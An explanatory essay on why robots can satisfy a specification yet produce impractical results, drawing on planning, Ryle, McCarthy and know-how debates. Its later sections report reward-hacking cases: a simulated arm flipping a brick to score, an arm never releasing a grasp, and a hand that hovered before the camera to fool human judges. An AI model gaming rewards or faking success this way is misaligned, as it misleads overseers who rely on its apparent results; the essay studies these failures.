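# Why robots can follow a specification and still produce impractical results

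## From an instruction to a robot's action

A robot that takes requests in ordinary language can meet every stated requirement and still produce something nobody can use. Suppose a person asks a household robot for five shelves of a given length and depth, and the robot leaves five boards of exactly that size on the floor.

The *instruction* is what the person says or writes to the robot, and it usually leaves much unsaid. The *specification* is the explicit set of conditions, goal or score used to judge whether the robot succeeded. The *intended outcome* is a result the person would accept as serving the purpose of the request. The boards meet the specification but not the intended outcome, because nobody told the robot that shelves sit one above another, off the ground, so that they can hold things. That fact is part of *common-sense knowledge*, which is what people take for granted about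 objects, physics and one another, and so rarely state.

### One request, step by step

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral dissertation in robotics, works through the request "bring the red book on the table to the sofa". Even this simple request is translated several times before the robot moves.

The robot first needs a goal that a program can test. In classical planning the goal consists of *predicates*, conditions that are either true or false of the scene, such as on(book, table) or holding(book). Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the finite list of predicates the robot works with, and $\xi_t$ the full physical state of the robot and the room at time $t$. The planner then works from an estimate of the set

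$$s_t = \{\,p \in \mathcal{P} : p(\xi_t) = 1\,\},$$

which contains the predicates that are true at that moment. Two rooms that differ only in something outside $\mathcal{P}$ have the same description. If no predicate covers whether the book lies shut or splayed open on its pages, no goal can ask for one or the other.

A language model often translates the instruction. ViLaIn, a system reviewed in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), turns an instruction and an observed scene into a list of objects, a starting state and a goal. The model writes the goal as it writes any text, one likely piece after another, and Quartey points out that a high probability does not prove that the translation kept the person's meaning. The words also need *grounding*, which means connecting them to the objects, places and actions in front of the robot. Several books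 may fit "red book", so a detector can correctly find a red book that isn't the one the person meant.

Some systems use a *reward* instead of a goal. A reward is a numerical score, and training pushes the robot towards whatever raises it. Language to Rewards, another system in the survey by Guo and colleagues, turns the instruction into a reward, and an optimiser then searches for movements that score well. If the person cared about something that doesn't affect the score, it has no influence on this search.

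The planner then works out a sequence of actions. Each available action has conditions for starting and effects that it should bring about. Picking up the book requires a free gripper and a book within reach; afterwards the book is in the gripper and no longer on the table. The planner chains actions until the effects of the last one meet the goal: approach the table, pick up the book, approach the sofa, place the book. A program can check this chain rigorously, but only against the goal it received. Quartey states that a plan can satisfy a specification even when the specification misrepresents the instruction. A goal that describes only the final state also leaves the route open, so a robot that should have kept out of one part of the room could cross it and still meet the goal.

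To carry out each action, the robot needs a *policy*, the rule or network that turns its observations into actions. Many policies learn from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task while the system records camera images and movements. Small errors matter because each one can move the robot into a position that the demonstrations hardly covered. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that most current models act only on the present moment, so anything the robot saw a minute ago and can no longer see does not affect its next movement.

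*Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) places a further layer of controllers beneath the policy to turn its commands into motion. A command may not have its intended effect when the controllers execute it, so a command to close the gripper is poor evidence that the gripper is holding the book.

The last step is to check whether the task succeeded. The system may test the goal predicates against a new estimate of the scene, or a model may estimate from the camera image whether the robot has completed the task. Quartey's learned skills output the conditions their movements are expected to produce, which the dissertation calls predictions because nothing has independently measured the result. A check built from the goal also misses anything the goal leaves out. If the goal is on(book, sofa), a book balanced on the edge of the armrest may well pass.

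Many systems make little use of what happens after they act. Guo and colleagues audited 105 papers on language in robots and other embodied agents, and only 30 reported a case where an observed outcome led to a revision that changed a later decision or attempt. Other systems may be able to do this even though the papers didn't report it.

### Two common designs

Current robots combine these steps in two main ways, both built on a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes in images and text and answers in text. In a hierarchical design, the VLM uses the request and the camera image to plan short subtasks, such as "pick up the red book", and sends them to separate skills that move the robot. The other design uses a single *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motion. Developers make a VLA by training a VLM further on robot data.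 RT-2, the first VLA, output its movements as text tokens, the units in which a language model writes words. The later model π0 was trained on about 10,000 hours of recordings of people steering robots by remote control.

Kadam and Parsa write the single-network policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}], \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t].$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images, $\ell_t$ for the instruction and $q_t$ for the measured state of the robot's joints and gripper. Given these, the policy assigns probabilities to possible blocks $A_t$ of the next $H$ movements. In the hierarchical version, a planner chooses a subtask $z_t$ from the instruction and all the images so far, and a lower policy then chooses $A_t$ from $z_t$, the current images and $q_t$. The probability of both choices together is the planner's probability for $z_t$ multiplied by the lower policy's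 probability for $A_t$. Only the planner receives $\ell_t$. If the person said that the book is for a guest with a bad back, and the planner outputs "place the book on the sofa", the lower policy chooses where on the sofa to put the book without receiving that information.

Giving the lower policy access to everything creates another problem, because it can learn to act without following the plan. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) studied a design in which a planner predicts waypoints (a target pose for the robot, a gripper state and a duration) and a smaller network turns each waypoint into movements. That network also receives the planner's internal representation of the images and the instruction. Ordinary training rewards the network only for matching the recorded movements and doesn't require it to rely on the waypoints. The experiments found mismatches between the planner's waypoints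 and the network's movements. Guo and colleagues warn more generally that a plan in plain words may not match the scene, and that the robot may not be acting on it.

A single vision-language-action model (VLA) avoids the handover because it receives the instruction as an input each time it selects a movement. But as Quartey observes, such a policy can use the meaning of a task without ever expressing it as a specification that someone could check. The closest substitute for that specification is probably the demonstrations the model was trained on.

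The boundary between the designs is blurry. *VLAMotor* (2026) classes the model π0.5 as hierarchical, with a planning component and a policy component, while Kadam and Parsa count it as one network that writes out a subtask before it moves the robot. Most published work on VLAs has been about the single-network design, which *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) calls "flat".

### Knowing the steps and judging the case

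The robot with the five boards has some knowledge of shelves. *Procedural knowledge* here means knowing the steps, parts and quantities a task requires, such as the number and length of the boards, which screws to use, and the order of assembly. *Practical judgement* is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, including when a procedure does not fit it. A carpenter with both will notice that the wall is too weak for the brackets and stop, even if the instruction sheet says to continue.

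The distinction draws on two philosophers but does not exactly match either one's account. Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them and can recite them but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. Adding a rule about when to use the others would not help, because he would have to apply that rule well too, and so on without end.

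Ryle later gave the idea a form that suits machines fairly well in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A good clock keeps time and a drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls either intelligent, because to be intelligent is "not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them". He added that a maxim is always somewhat general, so it cannot contain every detail of the case in which someone will need it. Likewise, a robot's specification cannot contain every detail of the situations in which the robot will act.

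"Procedural" is therefore narrower here than Ryle's know-how. For Ryle, someone who knows how to put up shelves is ready to notice and correct mistakes, so know-how already includes much of practical judgement. Mastery of steps and quantities is closer to what he called drill, which produces performances that need no intelligence. He would presumably have classed some of it, such as knowing the number of boards in a unit, as "knowing that".

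Philosophers disagree about whether know-how is a separate kind of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a person who watches a swimmer and correctly learns that this is a way to swim, but would still drown in the pool. Those who hold that know-how is knowledge of facts often reply that a person must know the fact in a practical form. One proposal models that form on a computer program, which breaks a task into operations the system can already execute. On that proposal, a robot that can cut and place boards might well know how to make shelves, but it could still lay them on the floor.

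Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* is the older source for the idea of judging the particular case. Aristotle argues that practical wisdom requires knowing particulars as well as general truths, because action deals with particulars. A man who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not produce health; a man who knows that chicken is wholesome is more likely to. Only this recognition of particulars carries over to a household robot. Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom, which in its full sense concerns living well as a whole, from craft, the reasoned capacity to make things, and building a shelf is craft.

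### Four causes of a bad result

A robot can produce a useless result for reasons other than poor judgement. If someone tells a robot to put the milk away and finds the carton warm the next morning, quite different faults could have caused it.

The cause may be *underspecification*, where several outcomes satisfy an instruction or specification but only some of them are intended. Suppose the robot's goal is for the carton to be off the counter and behind a closed door. Putting the carton in the larder meets that goal as well as putting it in the fridge, and the larder is nearer.

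It may be *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose the robot learned from a reward that falls with every object its camera detects on the counter. In practice runs it happened to slide a carton behind the toaster, which raised its score, and further training strengthened the habit. Gaming also requires a gap between the objective and the purpose, but here the bad behaviour scores higher, whereas the robot with the larder merely had no reason to prefer the fridge.

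In a case of *misperception*, the goal may be good. Suppose the specification names the fridge, but the fridge is behind a panel that matches the cupboards, and the robot mistakes the neighbouring door for the fridge's. It then puts the milk behind the wrong door and records that the milk is in the fridge.

The robot may also identify the right door and pull, but fail to break the seal and leave the carton where it was. This is a *capability failure*, meaning that the robot could not perceive, plan or move well enough, regardless of what it understood. Misperception is strictly a form of capability failure, but it deserves a separate name because a robot that misreads the scene may also misread the result and pass its final check, while a robot that cannot open a door will often register the failure.

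Comparing the kitchen with the specification largely distinguishes these failures. If the carton is behind a closed door, as the goal required, or out of the camera's view, as the reward required, the robot met the specification and the specification is at fault. If the specification required the milk to be in the fridge and it is somewhere else, the fault is in a later stage, such as perception, planning or movement. The test is harder to run on a single VLA, which may have no written goal to compare with, and real failures can have several causes.

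The diagnosis matters because different failures need different repairs. A stronger gripper would help a robot that can't open the fridge, but it wouldn't stop a robot from putting the milk in the larder, and might make it do so more reliably. Better cameras and steadier hands wouldn't have helped with the five boards on the floor either, because the boards are the right size and undamaged.

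## How a specification lets in a useless result

The robot that left five boards on the floor did what its specification required, so the fault lies in the specification. To describe that fault, let $\Omega$ be the set of all conceivable outcomes of the robot's work, where an outcome includes anything that happened along the way, such as a scratched floor. Let $S$ be the set of outcomes that meet the specification, and $I$ the set of outcomes that the person would accept.

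### Two kinds of error

The boards on the floor belong to $S \setminus I$, the outcomes that pass the test but that the person doesn't want. The opposite error involves $I \setminus S$, the outcomes that the person would have been happy with but that fail the test. If the specification requires boards 2 cm thick and the only boards in the house are 2.2 cm thick, a good set of shelves made from them fails. The robot might then report that the job is impossible, or look for something worse that passes.

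A specification is underspecified when $S$ has members both inside and outside $I$. The set $S$ can also be empty. For example, five shelves, each 2 cm thick, with 35 cm gaps between them need $5 \times 2 + 4 \times 35 = 150$ cm of height, so no design can satisfy a specification that also limits the total height to 120 cm.

The natural repair for a bad result is another clause. If $C$ is the set of outcomes that satisfy the new clause, the new specification is $S \cap C$, and

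$$(S \cap C) \setminus I \;\subseteq\; S \setminus I, \qquad I \setminus (S \cap C) \;\supseteq\; I \setminus S.$$

Adding a clause to a specification may exclude some bad results and can't let in new ones. But it also can't make a good result pass if it was already failing, and it may make more good results fail.

Adding a clause to a specification can raise the chance of a bad result. Suppose ten outcomes satisfy the specification, six good and four bad, and the robot picks one at random, so the chance of a bad one is 40%. A new clause that rules out three good outcomes and one bad one leaves three of each, and the chance rises to 50%. Real robots don't pick at random, but the example shows why the number of loopholes closed is a poor measure of progress.

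The set $I$ is an idealisation, because people often don't know what they would accept until they see it, and they may prefer some acceptable results to others. This hardly matters for the shelves, because the bad results are far from the boundary of $I$.

### The shelves, clause by clause

The first clause, "five boards, 80 by 30 by 2 cm", specifies the number and size of the boards but not where they go. A 10 cm stack on the floor would satisfy it, and so would one board in each of five rooms.

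Suppose the person sees the stack and adds "35 cm apart", meaning vertical gaps. This requirement rules out the stack but doesn't specify a direction, so the robot can lay the boards side by side across the floor with 35 cm between neighbours. The boards then cover a strip $5 \times 30 + 4 \times 35 = 290$ cm long and 80 cm wide. This is arguably worse than the stack, which left room to walk.

The third clause is "fixed between two 180 cm side panels", where the panels are as deep and as thick as the boards. This rules out the strip on the floor, which is 290 cm long, because the panels cannot reach all of it. The boards now have to face one another along the panels, like the rungs of a ladder, and the five boards with their gaps take up 150 of the 180 cm. For the first time, the robot has to build something that looks like a shelf unit. But the robot may still leave the unit lying on its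 back. The boards then stand on their long edges and divide the unit into compartments that open upwards. Someone could drop books into the compartments, but a board can support things only on its 2 cm edge.

This clause also rules out five boards on wall brackets, which the person might have preferred to a unit.

The fourth clause, "boards level", rules out a unit lying on its back or its side. But the robot could nail a thin sheet of hardboard across the back to stop the unit swaying, which is sensible and which no clause forbids. The unit would then have one open side, and the robot could stand it with that side against the wall. The five boards would be level, correctly spaced and firmly fixed, but nobody could reach them. The clause also rules out a useful design, a sloping shelf for shoes or magazines.

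A fifth clause could require the open side to face the room. The robot could then put the unit in front of the door.

### Why measurements cannot tell up from down

An extra measurement ruled out the stack, and the length of the panels ruled out the strip. No further measurement of this sort would have ruled out the unit lying on its back.

To see why, mark points on the finished unit, such as the corners of every board and panel, and call their positions $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Tipping the unit over and carrying it somewhere else moves each point to

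$$x_i' = R\,x_i + t,$$

where $R$ is a rotation matrix and $t$ is a shift that is the same for every point. A rotation matrix multiplied by its own transpose gives the identity matrix, so $R^{\top}R$ drops out of the squared distance between any two points:

$$\lVert x_i' - x_j' \rVert^2 = (x_i - x_j)^{\top} R^{\top} R\,(x_i - x_j) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 .$$

Neither turning the unit onto its back nor shifting it changes the distance between any two of its points, so its lengths and the angles between its parts stay the same. The number of parts doesn't change either. A clause that depends only on counts, lengths and distances between parts is therefore true of the unit on its back exactly when it is true of the unit upright. Measuring to the nearest millimetre, or measuring a hundred more distances, would not distinguish the two positions.

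Turning the unit does change how useful it is, because the direction of gravity stays the same. Let $n$ and $u$ be vectors of length one, with $n$ perpendicular to a board's face and $u$ pointing straight up. The board is level when $|n \cdot u| = 1$. Tipping the unit onto its back turns $n$ through 90 degrees, and $|n \cdot u|$ falls to 0. Things start to fall off well before 90 degrees. A book on a board tilted by an angle $\theta$ slides once $\tan\theta$ exceeds the coefficient of friction, which happens at about 17 degrees if the coefficient is 0.3.

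The floor area changes too. Upright, the unit is 84 cm wide, including the two panels, and 30 cm deep, so it covers about 0.25 square metres. On its back it covers 84 by 180 cm, or about 1.51 square metres, six times as much. Limiting the floor area to 0.3 square metres would have excluded the flat unit without a rule about which way up it should be. But somebody would have had to think of that limit, and a planner may well choose to leave the unit flat because that position can be easier to reach.

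At least one clause therefore has to relate the unit to something outside it. "Boards level" relates it to gravity. "Lowest board 10 cm above the floor" can help because it is measured from the floor. Even "180 cm high" would do, because height is measured vertically. Someone who writes "180 by 84 by 30" relies on the reader to know which number is the height.

The unit could end up facing the wall for the same reason. Turning it about a vertical axis leaves $n \cdot u$ unchanged for every board, so a clause about level boards can't determine which way the unit faces, and the specification also needs a clause about the wall or the room.

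### Could more clauses finish the job?

Each gap so far could be closed by adding an obvious clause, but closing every gap this way is harder than it looks. The computer scientist John McCarthy explained why in *Circumscription* (1980). In 1960 he had proposed a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences of logic and choose its actions by deduction. The proposal immediately ran into what he called the *qualification problem*, which is that stating when an action will succeed seems to require an impractical number of conditions. For example, a rowboat will get someone across a river if the oars and rowlocks are present, are unbroken, and fit each other. Anyone can think of more conditions, and adding them makes the rule almost impossible to use.

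McCarthy's second example is more like the case of the shelves. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined a man, whom he called "an inventive dunce", who answers that they should walk half a mile upstream and cross by the bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't exclude one either. Once the questioner excludes bridges, the man suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row. When he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

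The bridge and the helicopter belong to $S \setminus I$, since they get everyone across in a way the questioner never meant to allow. The leak and the sea monster instead concern whether a plan will work at all, which is the qualification problem in its strict sense. The shelves mostly raise the first difficulty, but both difficulties arise because any description leaves out far more than it mentions.

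McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add to the puzzle that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, because people don't need to be told this. He suspected that the only wording that would exclude every unintended solution would amount to dictating a particular notation, in which three digits give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. There are only $4 \times 4 \times 2 = 32$ such triples, and the solution he gives goes from 331 to 000 in eleven crossings. Nobody can propose a bridge in this notation. A fixed list of predicates limits a robot's plans in the same way, but it also leaves the robot unable to represent details outside the list, such as whether the book lies shut or splayed open.

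His own remedy was to let a program jump to conclusions in a controlled way. Suppose the known facts, written $A(P)$, mention some property $P$. *Circumscription* adds the assumption that the only things with property $P$ are those that the facts force to have it:

$$\bigl[A(\Phi) \land \forall x\,(\Phi(x) \rightarrow P(x))\bigr] \;\rightarrow\; \forall x\,(P(x) \rightarrow \Phi(x)).$$

Here $\Phi$ is any candidate for a narrower version of $P$. If $\Phi$ satisfies everything the facts require of $P$, and everything with $\Phi$ also has $P$, then only things with $\Phi$ have $P$. Let $P$ be "prevents the crossing". If the facts give no reason to believe that the boat leaks or an oar is missing, the program concludes that nothing prevents the crossing, and it can plan to row. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this step, because an additional fact never cancels a conclusion there. With circumscription,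 the program withdraws its conclusion once it is given the fact that the boat leaks.

This works well for the bridge but would help little with the shelves. A unit on its back has the same five boards and two panels as an upright one, so assuming that nothing else exists doesn't favour either position. The program would need a rule such as "a shelf unit stands upright unless something prevents it". McCarthy stated that his method needs common-sense knowledge in that form, and collecting enough such rules is a large task.

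He also didn't claim that the conclusions would always be right, since they depend on the program having considered all the relevant facts. By convention, someone solving a puzzle can assume this has been done, but he wrote that someone beside a real river would treat the result as a hypothesis.

Some people had suggested handling the bridge by assigning it a low probability. McCarthy replied that people settle on the normal reading before bridges and sea monsters occur to them, so they usually have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. That seems right about people, but it doesn't show that a program couldn't weigh the possibilities if something else supplied the list.

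Despite the qualification problem, a person could perfectly specify a task with a finite number of distinguishable outcomes by listing every member of $I$. But to write that list, they would have to imagine and judge every outcome beforehand, which is the work they hoped to leave to the robot.

### A complete list still needs someone to apply it

Even a specification that listed every requirement might not be enough. Ryle described a chess player who could recite every maxim and still played badly. He was attacking the doctrine that an act is intelligent only because the person first considers a suitable rule or principle. But people can also consider rules well or badly, so on this doctrine, considering a rule intelligently would require first considering another rule, and so on without end.

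Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, applies the argument to following an assembly manual, a case very like the shelves. Following the manual itself takes one or more skills, because the reader has to know what a screw and a screwdriver are and how to use them. If people needed instructions for every skilled act, they would need a second manual to use the first, a third to use the second, and so on. So people must be able to exercise at least some skills without instructions.

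Scholars disagree about how to reconstruct Ryle's argument. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has three premises:

1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use one's knowledge of a fact, one has to contemplate that fact.

By the first premise, a carpenter fixing a board uses her knowledge of how to fix it. By the second, this is knowledge of some fact, perhaps that the screw goes in straight if she drills a small hole first. By the third, she has to contemplate this fact. But contemplating is also something she does, so she must know how to do it, which means contemplating another fact, and so on without end, so she never drives the screw. Since carpenters do fix boards, at least one premise must be false, and on this reading Ryle rejected the second.

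Ryle gave another version, borrowed from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a statement that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows, and a further statement linking all of these to the conclusion doesn't help either. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to carry out an operation, not having one more piece of information. Computers support his point. A program that proves theorems can get from "p" and "if p then q" to "q" because its programmers made that step an operation. If they had only stored the rule as another sentence, the program couldn't prove anything.

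### The reply from Stanley and Williamson

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson answered Ryle in a 2001 paper, "Knowing How". A review of Stanley's later book *Know How* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credits the paper with rekindling the debate. The reviewer suspects that many philosophers had confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it.

Stanley and Williamson accept the second premise but argue that the others don't work together. They argue that the first is plausible only for things people do intentionally. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. People can, however, contemplate a fact without intending to. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red, perhaps without having set out to think about it. Contemplating the fact then requires no further know-how, so the regress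 stops after one step. The philosopher Carl Ginet had already objected to the third premise in 1975, on the grounds that someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically, without first putting into words that this is how it opens.

If the regress argument fails, know-how can be knowledge of a fact. In the simplest version of this view, a person knows how to do something if they know that a particular method is a way to do it.

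Brian Weatherson revived the regress in 2017 by replacing intentional action with intelligent performance. Remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car, or bringing the right maxim to mind in a particular situation, can be intelligent without being intentional. If every intelligent performance requires know-how, and know-how is knowledge of facts, then using those facts intelligently requires more know-how, and the regress starts again. Defenders of the factual view can reply that checking the blind spot is evidence of know-how without being guided by it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. Stanley also argued that Ryle's own view faces the same problem, because if using knowledge of facts takes further know-how, then using know-how should too.

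The harder problem for the factual view is probably that someone could learn the right fact about swimming and still drown. The usual answer is that the person must know the fact in a practical form. Stanley also considered requiring the person to know of a way they could swim in their present physical state. Glick (2015) gives a counterexample to this second answer in *Practical modes of presentation*. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims. She watches a recording of herself and learns that this is how she can swim, which is true because her body hasn't changed, but she would still drown. Glick argues that the appeal to a practical form doesn't solve the problem either.

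Whichever side of this dispute is right, a robot needs some mechanism to act on its specification, and adding more sentences can't replace that mechanism. If Stanley and Williamson are right, a carpenter's know-how consists of facts, but on the most common version of their view she knows those facts in a form that already connects with action. A sentence added to a specification doesn't have that form until something in the robot gives it that form. If Ryle is right, no sentence would be enough.

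The clause "boards level" shows where this point might be. A programmer could define level as within one degree of horizontal, mount a sensor on the gripper and write a routine that returns yes or no. The routine doesn't look up a further rule for applying itself, so there is no infinite regress and the robot can carry on building. Ryle's argument therefore shows that the ability to apply the clauses has to come from something other than more clauses, not that a machine can't build good shelves. The routine may still give an impractical result in a particular house. If the floor slopes by two degrees, someone has to decide whether to wedge the unit until its boards are level or let it stand squarely on the floor and fail the test.

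Ryle called rules "banisters for toddlers", useful to people who are still learning. A cabinetmaker could probably work from the instruction "five shelves for the alcove". Each clause in the robot's specification covers something the cabinetmaker would do without a rule.

### Settings that someone has closed in advance

An engineer might find all this too gloomy. Factories give machines narrow, explicit specifications every day, and most of what they make is usable.

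The engineer has a good point, and the sets show why. A robot can only produce outcomes that its setting permits. If $F$ is the set of outcomes that can actually occur there, the dangerous ones are

$$(S \cap F) \setminus I.$$

Adding clauses makes $S$ smaller, but an engineer can make $F$ smaller instead. Suppose a factory builds the same shelf unit using a jig, a frame that holds parts in position, to keep the two panels upright. A feeder delivers each board face up, and the robot only pushes boards into place and drives screws. Its specification might list only spacings and screw positions. By the rotation argument, a unit on its back would still pass, but the jig makes that outcome impossible, so the gap in the specification does no harm here.

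Factories also make the same thing thousands of times, so when a new kind of bad result appears, it is worth adding a clamp or a clause to the specification to prevent it. An agreed drawing with tolerances defines what counts as a good unit, which makes $I$ far more definite than one person's idea of nice shelves.

McCarthy's contrast between the puzzle and the real river supports the engineer here. The factory is like the puzzle, except that people have made the convention true by keeping everything else out. In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) later distinguished "bounded informatic situations", where the relevant information has limits, from the general situation that common sense has to deal with.

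The engineer's reply has a limit, though, because people supplied the practical judgement before the robot started work. Somebody had to notice that shelf units must stand upright and then design a jig to keep them that way. Somebody also has to maintain the setup, because a worn clamp or warped boards can allow outcomes that the design had excluded. A household robot has less of this help. It may receive a request only once, in a room that nobody arranged for the task, from a person whose idea of a good result differs from the neighbour's.

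Parts of a home can still be closed in this way. A dishwasher has a sealed tub, racks that hold the plates at a useful angle, and a specification of little more than times and temperatures. It works well for almost everything people wash in it, but it runs the same programme on a cast-iron pan, which comes out clean and starts to rust.

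## How planning and learning find the unwanted result

When several outcomes meet the specification, a planner usually returns the one that minimizes a quantity such as time or energy, and a robot that learns by trial and error tends to end up with the rewarded behaviour that is easiest to reach. Neither selection is random, so if the result is bad, the robot may produce it every time.

### The cheapest set of shelves

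Suppose the robot's specification has only the first clause, five boards of 80 by 30 by 2 cm, and the boards already lie on the floor. Each has a volume of 0.0048 cubic metres, so a board of wood with a density of 700 kg per cubic metre weighs 3.36 kg. In a useful unit the boards would sit 10, 45, 80, 115 and 150 cm above the floor. These heights add up to 4 metres. Lifting a mass $m$ to a height $h$ takes energy $mgh$, so lifting all five boards takes

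$$E = mg\sum_i h_i = 3.36 \times 9.81 \times 4.00 \approx 132 \text{ joules}.$$

Laying the parts on the floor takes almost no energy. A real arm would use more than 132 joules to build the unit because it also has to lift its own weight, which makes the difference between the two even larger.

The gap is small, roughly the energy needed to raise a 70 kg person by one stair. But a planner that minimises energy only compares costs, so any gap is enough. With $S$ for the outcomes that meet the specification, $F$ for those that can actually occur, and $c(\omega)$ for the cost of an outcome $\omega$, it chooses

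$$\omega^{*} = \arg\min_{\omega \,\in\, S \cap F} c(\omega).$$

The set $I$ of results the person would accept affects the planner's choice only as far as the specification or the cost reflects it. The cost often favors less useful results, because much of what makes an object useful takes work, such as lifting, fastening and aligning. Many of the low-cost results in $S$ therefore tend to be half-finished. If a new clause excludes the lowest-cost result, the planner chooses the next lowest, which may be hardly better.

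Minimising cost isn't a mistake in itself. It also stops the robot from carrying every board round the house first.

Scoring each board separately would help only if the designer weighted the points correctly against energy use. Suppose each raised board earns points equivalent to 30 joules. Raising the five boards takes about 3, 15, 26, 38 and 49 joules, from lowest to highest. A robot that maximises points minus energy would put up the lowest three and leave the other two on the floor.

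### The upside-down brick

A robot that learns from a reward can also miss a good result by never coming across it. Early in training, its movements are close to random, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose an untrained arm tips a brick over once in a hundred attempts and stacks it on another brick once in a million. In a thousand attempts, it will tip the brick about ten times and have about a 0.1% chance of stacking it even once. If tipping earns any reward, the arm will probably learn to do that first.

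In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm made no progress when only a finished stack earned a reward, so the team added *shaping rewards*, which are smaller rewards for progress towards the goal. In one version, the arm earned 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it.

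The program counted a brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick", according to the paper. But the measured height depends on which point of the brick is used. At some stage the team calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point, and the arm learned to earn the reward by flipping the brick over.

The paper mentions the flip in half a sentence. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, gave a fuller account, in which the reward was the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching it. It is easy to see why that reward would fail. Let $h$ be the height of a brick without its studs and $s$ the height of the studs. The studs of the lower brick fit inside the upper one, and a flipped brick rests on its own studs, so the bottom face of the brick is at

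$$z_{\text{stacked}} = h, \qquad z_{\text{flipped}} = h + s.$$

The flipped brick therefore scores at least as well as the stacked one, and it takes one clumsy push.

The two accounts don't quite agree. In Popov and colleagues' account, the flip earned the grasping reward, a quarter of the stacking reward, so a proper stack would still have scored higher. Either way, the program used the height of one point to assess the whole brick, and that height doesn't determine which way up the brick is.

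A commenter on a copy of *Specification gaming* on the forum LessWrong asked why the arm hadn't put the upside-down brick on top of the other one, which would have raised the bottom face even higher. The commenter guessed that flipping was a local optimum, a behaviour that small changes don't improve. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the arm found the easiest high score rather than the highest one.

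Another of the team's rewards led the arm to hold on to the brick and never stack it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. A rough calculation shows why this behavior can persist. With 100 steps left, holding the brick earns $100 \times 0.25 = 25$. If a successful stack earns close to 100 over the same period and a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to stack earns more on average only once more than a quarter of attempts succeed. An arm that rarely tries is unlikely to learn to succeed that often.

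The team overcame these problems, and its final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. The researchers also found that they could avoid using shaping rewards by starting attempts partway through successful runs, because the arm then came across finished stacks often enough to learn from the stacking reward alone.

### The grasp that only looked like one

A person judging the result could presumably tell a flipped brick from a stacked one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the written reward with human judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better clip in each pair. The system fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the robot on it.

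OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Human judges preferred clips of this behaviour, and training made it more common.

The geometry of the camera explains how this could happen. Measure positions from the camera, with $Z$ as the distance straight ahead. A simple camera with focal length $f$ shows the point $(X, Y, Z)$ at

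$$\left(\frac{fX}{Z},\; \frac{fY}{Z}\right),$$

and it shows $(2X, 2Y, 2Z)$ at the same place. A fingertip halfway to the object can therefore cover the same spot in the picture as a fingertip touching it. The judges would have needed some other cue to distance, and OpenAI's repair was to provide one by adding thick white lines to the scene.

The judges knew what a grasp was for and could recognise one, but the reward depended on what they could see in the clips.

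### A definition with two policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of this kind of failure. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the reward the designer wrote, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ its total under the reward that captures what the designer wanted. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if that set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

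$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the written score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. The written reward counts only the attic. Policy $\pi$ cleans the bedroom and kitchen, scoring 0 with a true value of 2. Policy $\pi'$ cleans only the attic, scoring 1 with a true value of 1. Training could therefore move the robot from cleaning two rooms to cleaning one. If the written reward also counts the bedroom, this can't happen as long as each policy either cleans a given room or doesn't. A higher score then requires cleaning at least one more of the two counted rooms, and the robot can lose at most the kitchen, so the true value can't fall.

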